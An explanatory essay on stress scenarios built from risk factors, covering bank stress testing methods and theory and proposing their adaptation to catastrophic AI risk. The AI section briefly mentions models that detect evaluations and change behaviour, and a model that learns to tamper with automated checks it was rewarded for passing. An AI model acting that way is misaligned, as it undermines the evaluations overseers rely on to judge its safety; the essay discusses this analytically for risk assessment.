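# Stress scenarios built from risk factors and their use for advanced AI

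## Forecasts, scenarios and risk factors

A stress scenario is a hypothetical set of adverse changes in the conditions that drive losses. An organisation works out how much it would lose if those changes happened, and whether it could absorb the loss. The method has been used longest in banking. The International Monetary Fund began testing banking systems this way in the late 1990s, and most major jurisdictions made such tests compulsory after the 2008 financial crisis (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Federal Reserve staff working paper, 2026). Researchers have since proposed the method as a model for judging catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

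A risk factor, which some authors call a risk driver, is any condition that raises or lowers losses when it changes. Examples include unemployment for a bank and, for an AI developer, the strength of the safeguards against misuse of its product.

### One mortgage, four ways of thinking about the future

Canadians face a small stress test when they apply for a home loan. The country's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), requires the lenders it regulates to test most new uninsured borrowers at a higher interest rate than they will pay. OSFI's *Minimum qualifying rate for uninsured mortgages* sets the test rate at the greater of 5.25% and the contract rate plus two percentage points.

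A household that borrows $400,000 over 25 years at 4% pays about $2,100 a month. At the test rate of 6%, it would pay about $2,560, and the lender wants to see an income that could cover that.

Suppose the household must renew the loan in five years and wonders what rate it will then face. An economist might forecast 4.5%. This is a central forecast, the single path the forecaster considers most likely or takes as typical. A more careful economist might give a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to every range of outcomes. For example, there might be an even chance that the rate lies between 4% and 5%, and one chance in ten that it is above 6%.

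A narrative scenario describes how trouble could arise, but not how likely it is. For example, a war closes a shipping route, oil prices jump, inflation returns, the central bank raises interest rates, and a household renews its mortgage at 5.5% just as one earner's employer cuts hours.

The 6% test is a stress scenario in its simplest form. OSFI attaches no story to it, and the extra two points stand in for several kinds of bad luck, including lower income, higher household expenses and more expensive credit. Stress scenarios for banks usually do come with a story, so they overlap with narrative scenarios. A scenario is a stress scenario if somebody chose its adverse conditions to test whether something can withstand them.

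Central banks also use forecasts and scenarios. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve's staff expected the US economy to grow by 1.3% in 2008. They also wrote a "Credit Crunch" scenario, in which lenders sharply tightened credit and output shrank by 0.4%, but they did not assign it a probability. Economists at the New York Fed put the chance of negative growth at roughly 15%, but that figure does not by itself identify a cause. Policymakers could not have learned how likely a credit crunch was from either the scenario or the 15% estimate.

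Adrian and colleagues try to connect scenarios to a probability distribution by weighting the scenarios so that their mixture comes as close as possible to the distribution. They warn that the weights are generally not the scenarios' probabilities. The weights are probabilities only if all the scenarios come from one model and together cover every possibility without overlap, which a few economic scenarios rarely do. They also distinguish scenarios for monetary policy, which typically cover large but not extreme risks, from supervisory stress tests, which deliberately test the tail, the rare and very bad end of the distribution.

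### Why a scenario that never happens is not wrong

If the household renews at 4.3%, the forecast of 4.5% was slightly too high. The 1.7-point gap between 4.3% and the 6% used in the stress test is not a forecast error, because nobody had claimed that the rate would reach 6%. The lender claimed only that this household could still pay if the rate went to 6%, and five years without such a rise neither confirm nor refute that claim.

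Bank supervisors say that their stress scenarios are not forecasts. The Federal Reserve (2026) published a scenario in which US unemployment climbs to 10%, and told readers not to take it as a prediction. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, released a baseline path and a severely adverse path together, as RegReport described in *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26* (2026). The baseline follows a survey of private forecasters, while the severely adverse path is hypothetical and is used to assess whether institutions are strong enough.

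Stress scenarios can still be wrong or badly designed. The conditional claim is wrong if rates do reach 6% and households that passed the test default in large numbers. Even if rates never reach 6%, a critic can object that the scenario is too mild, that its parts are inconsistent, or that it omits a real threat to the household, such as divorce. The people who design the test have to answer these objections.

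It is harder to know how much preparation is enough. A household could test its budget against mortgage rates of 9% or 12%, but if it kept raising the rate, it would never buy a home. Policymakers who see an adverse scenario ask whether it warrants a response, and Adrian and colleagues point out that the answer depends on information the scenario does not provide. People who use scenarios therefore tend to reintroduce some rough sense of likelihood. When US supervisors tested the largest banks in early 2009, they chose an adverse scenario such that each economic variable had a roughly 10 to 15% chance of turning out worse than the scenario assumed, according to Toronto Centre's *Supervisory Stress Testing* (2024), a primer for financial supervisors.

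### From risk factor to decision

A rise in unemployment causes losses at a bank only through some route, called a transmission channel. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, defines these channels in *Climate-related risk drivers and their transmission channels* (2021) as the causal chains that lead from a driver to a financial risk. For loans, it describes two effects. Borrowers who lose income find it harder to repay, and a fall in the value of their property leaves the bank with less to recover when they default.

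A loss function then calculates the size of the loss from the state of the risk factors. For a simple loan book, the bank multiplies the sum it has lent by the share of loans that default and by the share of each defaulted loan that it never gets back. It subtracts the result from its capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors, and compares what remains with a level set in advance.

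Regulators and banks use the comparison to make decisions. The Federal Reserve uses its stress test results, in part, to set how much capital large banks must hold, according to its *2026 final supervisory stress test scenarios* (2026). A bank's own board may respond to results by cutting its lending limits or rewriting its contingency plans.

For unfamiliar risks, the chain from risk factor to loss is often incomplete. When the Basel Committee reviewed research on climate risk in 2021, it found few studies that traced a climate driver through to its effect on banks. Most stopped at the effect on the wider economy, a sector or a single market. A scenario built on such research can estimate losses poorly even if it describes the shocks in detail.

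Losses can feed back into the economy. When a weakened bank lends less, the economy slows further and other banks lose more. Organisations can also respond through management actions, which are steps they say they would take to limit losses once the stress has begun, such as raising new capital or cutting costs. The household, for example, might take in a lodger. Toronto Centre calls a test static if it ignores such steps and dynamic if it allows them, and notes that a static test is the more extreme of the two. The result of a dynamic test depends partly on whether the promised steps would work.

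### Baseline, severity and plausibility

The baseline scenario is the ordinary path that analysts compare a stress scenario with to see what the stress adds. It is often the same as the central forecast, but institutions sometimes choose it late or do without it. In June 2020, staff at the European Central Bank built three pandemic scenarios and only afterwards picked one as the baseline. In April 2025, the Bank of Canada published two scenarios and no baseline because it judged that uncertainty over US trade policy would make any single path falsely precise. Stress scenarios can therefore be used without a baseline, but it is then harder to measure how much worse than normal they are.

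The severity of a stress scenario can mean how far its risk factors move from normal or how much loss follows, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, a rise of two percentage points in interest rates is the same move for every household, but it ruins only those with no slack in their budgets.

Plausibility is how well a combination of moves fits what is known about how the factors behave together. A scenario in which mortgage rates rise sharply while inflation disappears and the central bank cuts rates to zero would need a good explanation. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) calls for conditions that are "severe but plausible", with variables that are consistent with one another and a narrative that explains which risks the scenario captures. The same guidelines allow scenarios with no historical precedent when new vulnerabilities appear or when the records contain no severe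 crisis, so a plausible scenario need not have happened before. The further the factors move, the less plausible the combination becomes, and theorists have formulas for trading off severity against plausibility.

### Moving one factor, several, or working backwards

A sensitivity test moves one factor and holds the rest still. The Canadian mortgage rule is a test of this kind. A scenario test moves several factors together, usually because a single story links them. The difference matters because losses do not simply add up. Here is an invented bank with $100 million of home loans:

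| Situation | Loans that default | Share of each defaulted loan lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 2% | 25% | $0.5 million |
| Only defaults rise | 8% | 25% | $2 million |
| Only house prices fall | 2% | 50% | $1 million |
| Both happen | 8% | 50% | $4 million |

Separate sensitivity tests show extra losses of $1.5 million and $0.5 million, which suggests a total of $2 million. The extra loss in the joint scenario is $3.5 million, because the bank recovers less on each loan while more loans go bad.

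In a reverse stress test, the analyst first picks a bad outcome, such as insolvency, and then looks for scenarios that could produce it. If the household can spend at most $2,800 a month on its mortgage, it fails once the rate passes about 7%. It also fails at the present 4% if an earner loses a job and the household can no longer pay $2,100 a month. The search can reveal dangers that nobody would have thought to put in a scenario, but it still depends on the analyst's beliefs about what leads to failure.

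The choice among these tests depends on the purpose. Guidance for European supervisors, reproduced on the website Better Regulation, favours sensitivity tests for individual risks and scenario tests for a bank's overall capital. It suggests using reverse tests to judge whether the other scenarios are severe enough.

### Shared conditions and failures peculiar to one institution

A supervisory stress test applies the same shocks to many banks at once, so the supervisor can compare them and see where weakness at one might spread to others. This suits risks that all banks share, such as a recession, which affects every lender but does more harm to those with many risky loans.

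Other failures have little to do with shared conditions. For example, one bank's software may misprice a product for years, or a trader may hide his positions. A scenario based on changes in unemployment or house prices would not reveal either problem. The Basel Committee therefore tells banks to write scenarios around their own vulnerabilities as well as using those that supervisors prescribe.

Some differences between banks are differences in exposure to a shared factor, not peculiar failures. If one bank has twice as many property loans as its neighbour, a common scenario will capture that difference as long as the loss function includes the loan book. The hidden trades are a flaw that the scenario has no variable for, so making the recession deeper does not help to reveal them.

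### The same distinction for AI

An AI system consists of a model, which is a trained program, and the software, tools and controls around it. "Advanced" here refers to general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) surveys the evidence on such systems, with contributions from more than 100 experts. People usually call a system an agent when it can use tools and pursue a task over many steps with little supervision.

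Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale. The harm may come from misuse, such as someone using a system to help build a biological weapon, or from the system's own behaviour, such as an agent damaging infrastructure without being asked to.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop such harm, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, limiting who has access, and monitoring use. Safeguard strength is an obvious candidate for a risk factor, but its present value is hard to establish. In an update to an earlier edition of the safety report, Bengio (2025) writes that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between applications. A bank supervisor who sets unemployment at 10% in a scenario can look up the current rate, but anyone who wants to halve the strength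 of a safeguard must first find out how much harm it prevents now.

Developers and outside researchers study AI models through evaluations, in which they give a model tasks and record what it does. Some evaluations measure capability, which is what the model can do, while others measure propensity, which is what it tends to do in given circumstances. A model might be able to write working attack code but refuse to in almost every conversation, so evaluators cannot infer its propensity from its capability.

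Propensity is also hard to measure because some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the 2026 safety report carried by AAP. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Bank managers, by contrast, may make their accounts look better for an examiner, but the examination does not change how often the loans default.

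Some conditions affect all AI systems at once, such as attackers' skill or commercial pressure to release products quickly. These correspond to the recession in the bank's scenario. A model-specific failure instead comes from how developers trained or set up one model or model family. For example, a model rewarded in training for passing automated checks might learn to tamper with them. Rival models facing the same attackers and market might never do this.

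As with banks, a model's greater exposure to a shared condition counts as a shared risk rather than one specific to that model. If one model's refusals fail sooner than another's as attackers improve, a common scenario can account for this difference, provided somebody has measured it. A flaw specific to one model can also become a shared condition if several developers adopt the same training method or build on the same underlying model.

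Can the method be adapted to advanced AI, a field with few past disasters to calibrate against and no settled loss function? If it can, which failures of particular models would it still miss?

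## Theory: how a severe and plausible scenario is chosen

Theorists treat the trade-off between severity and plausibility as an optimisation problem. They quantify both plausibility and loss, then find either the largest loss at a given level of plausibility or the most plausible scenario that produces a given loss.

In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) worked out a way to search for severe but plausible scenarios for loan portfolios, because they distrusted scenarios that experts pick by hand. An expert who relies on past crises can miss a harmful combination that has not happened yet, and the managers of a bank that survives the expert's scenario then believe it is safer than it is. If the expert's scenario is far-fetched, managers do not know whether to act on an alarming result.

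### Measuring plausibility

In an invented example, a bank's losses depend on two factors, a rise in unemployment (x₁) and a fall in house prices (x₂). Both are measured in standard deviations, so 1 is a typical move and 3 is a very large one. Their correlation is 0.5, so when unemployment rises by one standard deviation, house prices fall by half a standard deviation on average.

Suppose unemployment rises by 3 and house prices fall by 3. That would be a bad year, but the two moves are consistent with each other. If unemployment and house prices both rise by 3, each move is as large as before, but the combination is much more unusual. A measure of plausibility therefore has to be lower for the second case.

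Breuer and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly the number of standard deviations in a joint move once correlations are taken into account. For two factors with unit variance and correlation ρ, it is

distance = √[(x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

The first combination, (3, 3), is at a distance of 3.46 from normal, and the second, (3, −3), is at a distance of 6. A greater distance means a less plausible scenario, so the second is less plausible. For any number of factors, the distance is √(x′Σ⁻¹x), where x is the list of moves and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor varies and how each pair varies together.

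The distance ranks scenarios correctly only if the factors follow an elliptical distribution, in which equally likely combinations of factor values form ellipses around the average. The normal distribution is elliptical, and so are some distributions with more frequent extremes.

### The worst case at a given distance

Now suppose the bank loses 3x₁ + x₂, in millions of dollars. The designer sets a limit k on the distance and looks for the greatest loss within it. When losses are a weighted sum like this one, the answer has a simple form. If w is the list of weights, here (3, 1), then

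worst scenario = kΣw / √(w′Σw)

worst loss = k√(w′Σw)

The first entry of Σw is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5, and the second is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5. Multiplying these by the weights and adding gives w′Σw = 3 × 3.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 13. The square root, 3.61, is the standard deviation of the bank's losses. With k = 3, the worst scenario is (2.91, 2.08) and the loss is $10.8 million.

The formula works because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no scenario can produce a loss greater than 3.61 times its distance. Only scenarios that move the factors in proportion to Σw reach this maximum. A factor therefore moves far in the worst case if the bank is heavily exposed to it, or if it tends to move with another factor that hurts the bank. In this example, house prices have a third of the weight of unemployment but move 71% as far.

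| Scenario | Unemployment rise (x₁) | House price fall (x₂) | Loss ($ million) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unemployment moves | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3.46 |
| House prices follow as they usually do | 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Worst case at distance 3 | 2.91 | 2.08 | 10.8 | 3 |
| Most plausible scenario with a loss of 10 | 2.69 | 1.92 | 10 | 2.77 |

A scenario that raises unemployment by 3 and leaves house prices alone is both milder and less plausible than the worst case, though its designer might think it a cautious simplification. House prices rarely stay unchanged when unemployment jumps.

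Breuer and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Banks have hundreds or thousands of risk factors, so a designer normally stresses a handful and must decide what to do with the rest. The designer could set them to their latest values or their long-run averages. Setting them to their expected values given the stressed factors, as in the second row of the table, is more plausible than either, and no other choice of values is more plausible. Letting them vary at random around those expected values is equally plausible but takes more computing.

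The theory does not fix k. If the factors are normally distributed, the example bank has about a 1 in 740 chance of losing more than $10.8 million. The designer must judge whether that is rare enough.

Earlier researchers had instead searched the region that contained a fixed share of all outcomes, such as 95%, which made the worst loss depend on how many risk factors the analyst used. Breuer and colleagues give the example of two managers who test the same bond portfolio. One describes each yield curve with seven maturities and uses 150 factors in all, while the other uses fifteen maturities and 310 factors. The second manager finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large, because with normally distributed factors the 95% region extends to a distance of about 13.4 for 150 factors and 18.8 for 310. If both managers fix the distance rather than the share of outcomes, adding a factor that has no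 effect on the portfolio does not change the worst loss.

### Loans in Swiss francs

Breuer and colleagues tried the search on model portfolios of 100 one-year loans, each worth €10,000. Customers borrowed in euros in some portfolios and in Swiss francs in others. The risk factors were economic output, the interest rates in the two currencies and the exchange rate. In normal conditions the bank expected a profit of about €16,000 on each portfolio.

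The hand-picked scenario was a 3% fall in output, with the other factors at their expected values given that fall. It lay at distance 5.42. A search then identified the worst scenario at the same distance. For the franc portfolio with the riskier borrowers, the hand-picked scenario reduced the expected profit by only about €50. The worst scenario turned the profit into an expected loss of about €98,000, more than the €80,000 of regulatory capital required for the portfolio.

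The difference came from the exchange rate. Customers who earn euros and owe francs have more to repay when the franc rises, and many of them default. For the euro loans, output was the most important factor, and the worst scenario was only slightly worse than the hand-picked one. A supervisor who gave both portfolios the recession scenario would have missed the main danger to the franc loans.

To find the most important factor, Breuer and colleagues move each factor alone to its worst-case value and measure what share of the worst loss this produces. If losses are a weighted sum of the factors, the shares add up to 100%. For the riskier euro loans at distance 6, output accounted for 62% and the interest rate for 10%, and the remaining 28% arose only when both moved together.

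The worst scenario can also change direction as the search widens. For franc loans to the safer borrowers, the worst case within distance 4 was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the euro value of the bank's margin but still left a profit of about €13,900. Within distance 6, the worst case was a much stronger franc, with an expected loss of about €135,000, so a bank that searched only up to distance 4 would have prepared for the wrong move in the exchange rate.

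### Working backwards from the loss

In a reverse stress test, the designer looks for the most plausible scenario with a loss of q. In the example, this scenario is qΣw / (w′Σw). *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir, 2021) gives this formula for elliptical distributions. The scenario lies in the same direction as the one found by the worst-case search. For a loss of $10 million, it is (2.69, 1.92), at distance 2.77. Unemployment alone would have to rise by 3.33 to cause the same loss, which is less plausible, at distance 3.85.

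Cohort and colleagues use the reverse test to score existing scenarios. They take a scenario's loss, find the most plausible scenario with the same loss, and compare how likely the two are. The scenario that changes only unemployment gets a low score, because another scenario with the same $9 million loss is about 18 times as likely under a normal distribution.

Cohort and colleagues developed the method for clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of financial trades and must hold a fund against their members' defaults. In a trial on 264 invented bond portfolios, they added four scenarios to an original six. For one portfolio, a new scenario caused 2.2 times the loss of the worst original one and was about 19 times as likely. The original scenarios had moved interest rates in directions that hardly affected that portfolio. They advise using the scores only to reject poor scenarios,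 not to certify good ones.

Real banks have more complicated loss functions. In *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) add an index of geopolitical tension to the usual economic factors. Their model translates each scenario into default and recovery rates for the bank's corporate borrowers, allowing for some industries being more sensitive than others. It then calculates the losses on the whole portfolio and the resulting capital ratio, which is the bank's best-quality capital divided by its assets weighted for risk. A scenario can lower the ratio by using up capital or by making the remaining assets riskier. The design point, as they call it, is the most likely scenario that pushes the ratio below a chosen threshold.

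The threshold deserves as much care as the search. Hurlin and colleagues wanted to match the 2026 reverse test, in which the European Central Bank asks banks what could reduce their capital ratio by 300 basis points (three percentage points). But their formula multiplies the initial ratio by 0.97 instead of subtracting three percentage points. A bank that starts at 15% would then fail the test at 14.55% rather than 12%, and the search would return a much milder scenario than the supervisor intended.

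Using only the most likely scenario can also miss other routes to the same failure, such as the lost job in the mortgage example. Hurlin and colleagues therefore collect other scenarios that breach the threshold and are almost as likely as the design point, even if they involve quite different events.

Mathematically, we should expect large losses to arise in only a few ways. In the example, if the factors are normally distributed and the bank has lost exactly $10 million, unemployment has risen by 2.69 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the bank has lost $100 million, the average rise is ten times as large but the standard deviation is still 0.24, so the moves that produce a very large loss vary little relative to their size.

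Large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies very rare events, extends this result to many other distributions and loss functions. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) uses it to create scenarios worse than any on record. The method stretches past observations, multiplying the largest factor by a chosen number and smaller factors by less. With a stretch of 1.5, an observation of (9, 2) becomes (13.5, 2.43). The analyst keeps the stretched observations whose losses exceed the target. Deo proves that, far enough into the tail, these have the same typical pattern as real extreme losses.

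Deo tested the method on simulated networks of reinsurers and banks, giving it 250 to 1,000 observations to learn from. For the reinsurers, the target was a loss with a one in a thousand chance. A common alternative, the Gaussian copula, had the correct distribution for each factor but the wrong model of how extremes occur together. None of its 100,000 samples had a loss above the target, while the stretched observations came close to the true pattern. However, Deo knew the true pattern only because the data were simulated. The proof requires that extreme values of each factor become rare quickly enough and that losses grow in a regular way as the factors become very large.

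### A factor that nobody listed

Suppose the example bank has a third source of loss, attacks on its computer systems, which the designer has left out. This factor, x₃, has unit variance, a weight of 4 and no correlation with the economy.

The full loss is 3x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃. The attacks add 4² = 16 to w′Σw, raising it to 29, so the worst loss at distance 3 is 3√29, or $16.2 million. It occurs at (1.95, 1.39, 2.23), a scenario with a milder recession than before and a serious wave of attacks. The designer's search still returns (2.91, 2.08) and a loss of $10.8 million, the largest that any combination of unemployment and house prices can produce within distance 3.

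The designer's estimate of the odds is wrong too. Under a normal distribution with two factors, the bank has one chance in 740 of losing more than $10.8 million, compared with about one in 45 when all three factors are included.

A cautious designer who searched further out in the two-factor model would find a loss of $16.2 million at distance 4.48, but that loss would come from a terrible recession, and a bank that acted on it would prepare for the wrong thing. Suppose the bank bought insurance that removed its whole exposure to unemployment. The worst loss at distance 3 would fall from $10.8 million to $3 million in the designer's model, while the true worst loss would fall only from $16.2 million to $12.4 million.

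Because the missing factor is independent of unemployment, the bank's past losses in recessions don't help the designer account for it. If the two were closely correlated, those losses would reflect some of its effect. A bank with long records could still notice that something was wrong, because the attacks cause larger swings in its losses than the two listed factors do. Developers of advanced AI would not get this warning about catastrophic harm, because they have few past losses of that kind to study.

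### Why one scenario may not be enough

Even when the list of factors is complete, one scenario can miss many risks. The worst-case search finds the worst scenario for one portfolio, but a supervisor has many banks to test and often wants to examine more than one kind of trouble.

One approach is to simulate many futures and keep those that fit a chosen narrative. *Selecting adverse economic scenarios for the quantitative assessment of euro area banking* (Budnik, Dimitrov and Gross, 2020) describes how the European Central Bank did this during the pandemic. Its model combined economic and financial shocks drawn from historical data into several thousand paths for the economy and the banks. Staff kept paths that resembled the narrative, such as the economic effects of lockdowns, and that left the banking system's solvency in the worst 20% of simulated results. They reported the average of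 the selected paths so the result would not depend on a single path.

The story gives the scenario a meaning that a purely mathematical search lacks, and the simulations keep its parts consistent. However, an average is milder than the worst paths in the group. Budnik and colleagues also acknowledge that the method works poorly for future risks that the data do not yet reflect.

The problem is harder for banks that trade in financial markets, because the same rise in interest rates may cause heavy losses at one bank and large gains at another. The Federal Reserve publishes shocks to about 20,000 market prices and rates for its annual test. Banks could not easily run thousands of scenarios of that size, so Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Market Shock Scenarios*, look for a small set that covers most of the dangers. They begin with eight main factors, including US share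 prices, the ten-year interest rate and the price of gold. They take thousands of combinations of past moves in these factors and use statistical models to fill in the remaining prices and rates. For each bank and each quarter, they keep the scenarios that cause the worst 1% of results. They then group similar scenarios and choose the one nearest the centre of each group.

They illustrate the method with two invented firms that have opposite positions in US interest rates. About 300 simulated scenarios led to six with extreme losses, and these fell into two groups. The scenarios that represented the groups came from moves in interest rates in 2022 and 2002:

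| Scenario | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury yield rises by 1.17 points | loses $1.48 billion | gains $1.50 billion |
| Ten-year Treasury yield falls by 1.23 points | gains $1.59 billion | loses $1.29 billion |

A supervisor who used only one of these scenarios would have wrongly judged one of the firms safe. Adding the firms' results together would have been even more misleading, because the total is a gain in both scenarios.

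The grouping makes the chosen scenario somewhat less severe. Firm A loses $1.48 billion in that scenario, compared with $1.72 billion in its worst simulated one. The grouping can also drop a scenario that matters to only one firm. Abdymomunov and colleagues suggest comparing each firm's losses in the final and larger sets, and adding scenarios where the gap is too large. They also warn that eight main factors may miss risks that start elsewhere.

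### Choosing a scenario for what it teaches

*Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2023) models a supervisor who has only a rough idea of how exposed each bank is, whereas the methods so far assume that the designer knows. The supervisor asks the banks how much they would lose in a given scenario and uses the answers to update its beliefs about their exposures. It then decides whether to raise capital requirements for all banks or order particular banks to reduce particular risks.

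The worst-case scenario can fail to show where a bank's risk lies. If the example bank reports a loss of $10.8 million under (2.91, 2.08), its weights on unemployment and house prices might be 3 and 1, 3.71 and 0, or 0 and 5.2. The supervisor cannot tell which factor is the problem. If the supervisor instead moves unemployment alone by 3 and the bank reports a loss of $9 million, the weight on unemployment is exactly 3. A scenario that moves a single factor is therefore useful for locating the risk, even though it is a poor choice for measuring the worst loss.

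In this model, a supervisor should stress a factor more if banks' exposures to it are correlated with their other exposures, because the supervisor then learns about several risks from one answer. It should also stress a factor more if it expects banks to be heavily exposed to it, but only up to a point, because the answer will not change the supervisor's decision if it is already almost certain to intervene.

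Parlatore and Philippon fitted the model to data on US banks. When the supervisor could only set capital requirements, well-chosen scenarios added little to a simple rule based on an average bad state of the economy. They added much more when the supervisor could target particular risks, with a benefit comparable to a 10% fall in the cost of bank capital. The model assumes that banks answer truthfully and that losses are a weighted sum of the factors. Banks may keep quiet about risks they aren't asked about, so a factor missing from every scenario stays hidden in this model too.

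### Attaching weights to scenarios

When there are several scenarios, someone has to decide how much weight to give each one. Economists at the New York Fed used to assign the weights by judgement. Adrian and colleagues instead calculate the weights by matching the mixture of scenarios to a separate probability distribution. They treat each scenario as a range of outcomes with its own probabilities rather than as a single path.

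As a simplified example, suppose the economy has a 5% chance of shrinking under the baseline and a 65% chance under a credit-crunch scenario. If a separate forecast gives an overall chance of 15%, the credit-crunch scenario gets a weight of one sixth, because 5/6 × 5% + 1/6 × 65% = 15%. With a forecast of 8%, the weight falls to one twentieth. At 70%, no pair of weights works, and the designer needs a more severe scenario. The full method matches the whole distribution, not just the chance of shrinking.

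Adrian and colleagues applied the method to the Federal Reserve's scenarios of December 2007 and December 2018. The 2018 set nearly covered the risks in the probability distribution. The 2007 set gave only limited coverage of a severe downturn, and the weights changed sharply with the choice of forecast. The New York Fed, which traded in the markets every day and supervised the largest banks, saw much more danger in December 2007 than private forecasters did.

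The method is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a set of scenarios than for determining how likely each one is. It can reveal a gap only if the separate forecast includes the missing danger. If the forecasters and the scenario designers have both overlooked it, the weights will fit well despite the gap.

### What the methods assume

All these methods search only within a given list of risk factors. Breuer and colleagues write that their approach ensures that no harmful scenario goes unnoticed, but this holds only for scenarios the model can represent. The bank that left out cyber-attacks could still miss its largest risk even if it ran the search perfectly.

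The methods also need an estimate of how much the factors vary and how strongly they are correlated, usually from past data. In the example, if the true correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the worst loss at distance 3 would rise from $10.8 million to $11.8 million. If unemployment were twice as variable as the designer believed, the loss would be $19.7 million. Designers can easily underestimate variability when their data come from calm decades. In the model that Breuer and colleagues used for the franc loans, a 3% fall in output was a move of 5.42 standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in 30 million under a normal distribution. Output in the euro area fell by more than 4% in 2009, the year they published the paper.

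Finally, choosing a scenario requires knowing how the factors turn into losses, or at least the general form of the rule, as the supervisor in Parlatore and Philippon's model does. The franc loans show how a reasonable rule can fail. For the safer borrowers, a small rise in the franc increased the bank's profit. An analyst who had seen only small moves and extrapolated in a straight line would have wrongly concluded that a very strong franc was good for the bank.

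## Practice: how bank supervisors build and use stress scenarios

In practice, banks, investors and courts react to a stress test, and supervisors have to allow for those reactions when they design it. The theory leaves this out and treats the bank as fixed while a designer looks for the scenario that would hurt it most.

### The first US test in 2009

By the autumn of 2008, investors no longer trusted large American banks to know their own losses. The banks had complicated mortgage exposures and often could not answer questions about them. Investors assumed the worst and drove down bank share prices, which made it harder for the banks to raise capital. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) calls the first US stress test an ad hoc measure to restore confidence. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, was at the Treasury at the time.

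The Treasury and the Federal Reserve tested 19 institutions against a recession that was deeper and longer than forecasters expected, with a further severe fall in house prices. Supervisors estimated loss rates for each type of loan, checked the banks' data and assumptions, and published the results for each bank. Ten of the 19 had too little capital for the scenario and had to raise $75 billion in total. According to Barr, nine of the ten raised private capital within six months.

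Public money made the results easier to believe. Congress had already created a fund to support banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was guaranteeing their funding. A supervisor without such a backstop has a reason to hide a large shortfall in a bank's capital, because announcing it could start a run that nobody can stop. In 2009 the government could cover the shortfalls it found, so investors had less reason to suspect it of hiding them. Barr says the backstop played a big role in the test's success, and that the use of public money made rigour and openness doubly important.

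Bank shares recovered after the results came out in May, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default fell to its level before the worst of the crisis. Barr counts this as a success for the test. But the public fund, the guarantees and the Federal Reserve's other support were in place at the same time, so the recovery does not show how much the test achieved by itself.

### A recession every year

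Congress then made the test a permanent duty of the Federal Reserve. The 2009 scenario was a more pessimistic version of the consensus forecast, and supervisors estimated the losses together with the banks. The Federal Reserve now designs its scenarios within a published framework and calculates most losses with its own models, using detailed data from the banks.

The framework dates from 2013 and describes what the Federal Reserve calls the recession approach. The designers first choose a path for unemployment. They then choose paths for output, income and other variables that fit with it, based on how these variables moved together in US recessions after the Second World War. They may add risks that seem unusually high at the time.

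The framework calls for unemployment to rise by three to five percentage points, or by more if it would otherwise peak below 10%. If unemployment starts at 4.5%, it has to rise by at least 5.5 points, but if it starts at 8%, the usual three to five points take it past 10%. The rise is therefore largest when unemployment starts low and the economy is doing well. Without such a rule, banks would look safest at the top of a boom, when few borrowers default and banks have had few recent losses.

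### Building the 2026 scenario

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) gives paths for 28 variables over 13 quarters, from the start of 2026 to the first quarter of 2029. Sixteen describe the US economy, including unemployment, inflation, house prices, share prices and six interest rates. The other twelve are growth, inflation and the dollar exchange rate for the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan and developing Asia.

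The designers keep the baseline close to the average of private economists' forecasts in the Blue Chip surveys. In this scenario, unemployment rises slightly to 4.6% and then falls to 4.2%, while output growth settles at about 2% a year.

Supervisors begin the severely adverse scenario with a story in which investors suddenly become unwilling to take risks and the prices of risky assets collapse. Households then spend less, businesses cut jobs and investment, and the economy recovers slowly.

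The designers next consult guides, rules that limit the values they may choose for a variable. The framework already had guides for unemployment and house prices. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed tightening these and adding guides for other US and international variables, and the 2026 scenario follows the proposal.

A small model of the US economy then fills in output, disposable income, inflation and part of the path of interest rates, so that they are consistent with the rise in unemployment. In earlier years, the designers had used a similar model but adjusted its results by judgement to suit the story. These are the main results:

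| Variable | Baseline | Severely adverse scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 4.5% at the end of 2025 | falls to 4.2% by early 2029 | peaks at 10% in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Share prices | rise by 4 to 5% a year | fall by about 58% in three quarters |
| House prices | rise gradually | fall by 30% |
| Commercial property prices | rise by 4 to 5% a year | fall by 39% |
| Extra yield on medium-grade corporate bonds over Treasuries | rises from 1 to 1.5 percentage points | widens to 5.7 percentage points |

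For output, income and inflation, this procedure resembles Breuer and colleagues' advice for factors that a designer does not stress directly. But the designers do not search for the combination of factor changes that would hurt the banks most.

Interest rates on safe government debt fall in the scenario, as they usually do in a recession, so the banks' bonds gain value. A bank that would lose heavily if rates rose, as Silicon Valley Bank did before it failed in 2023, could still do well in this test.

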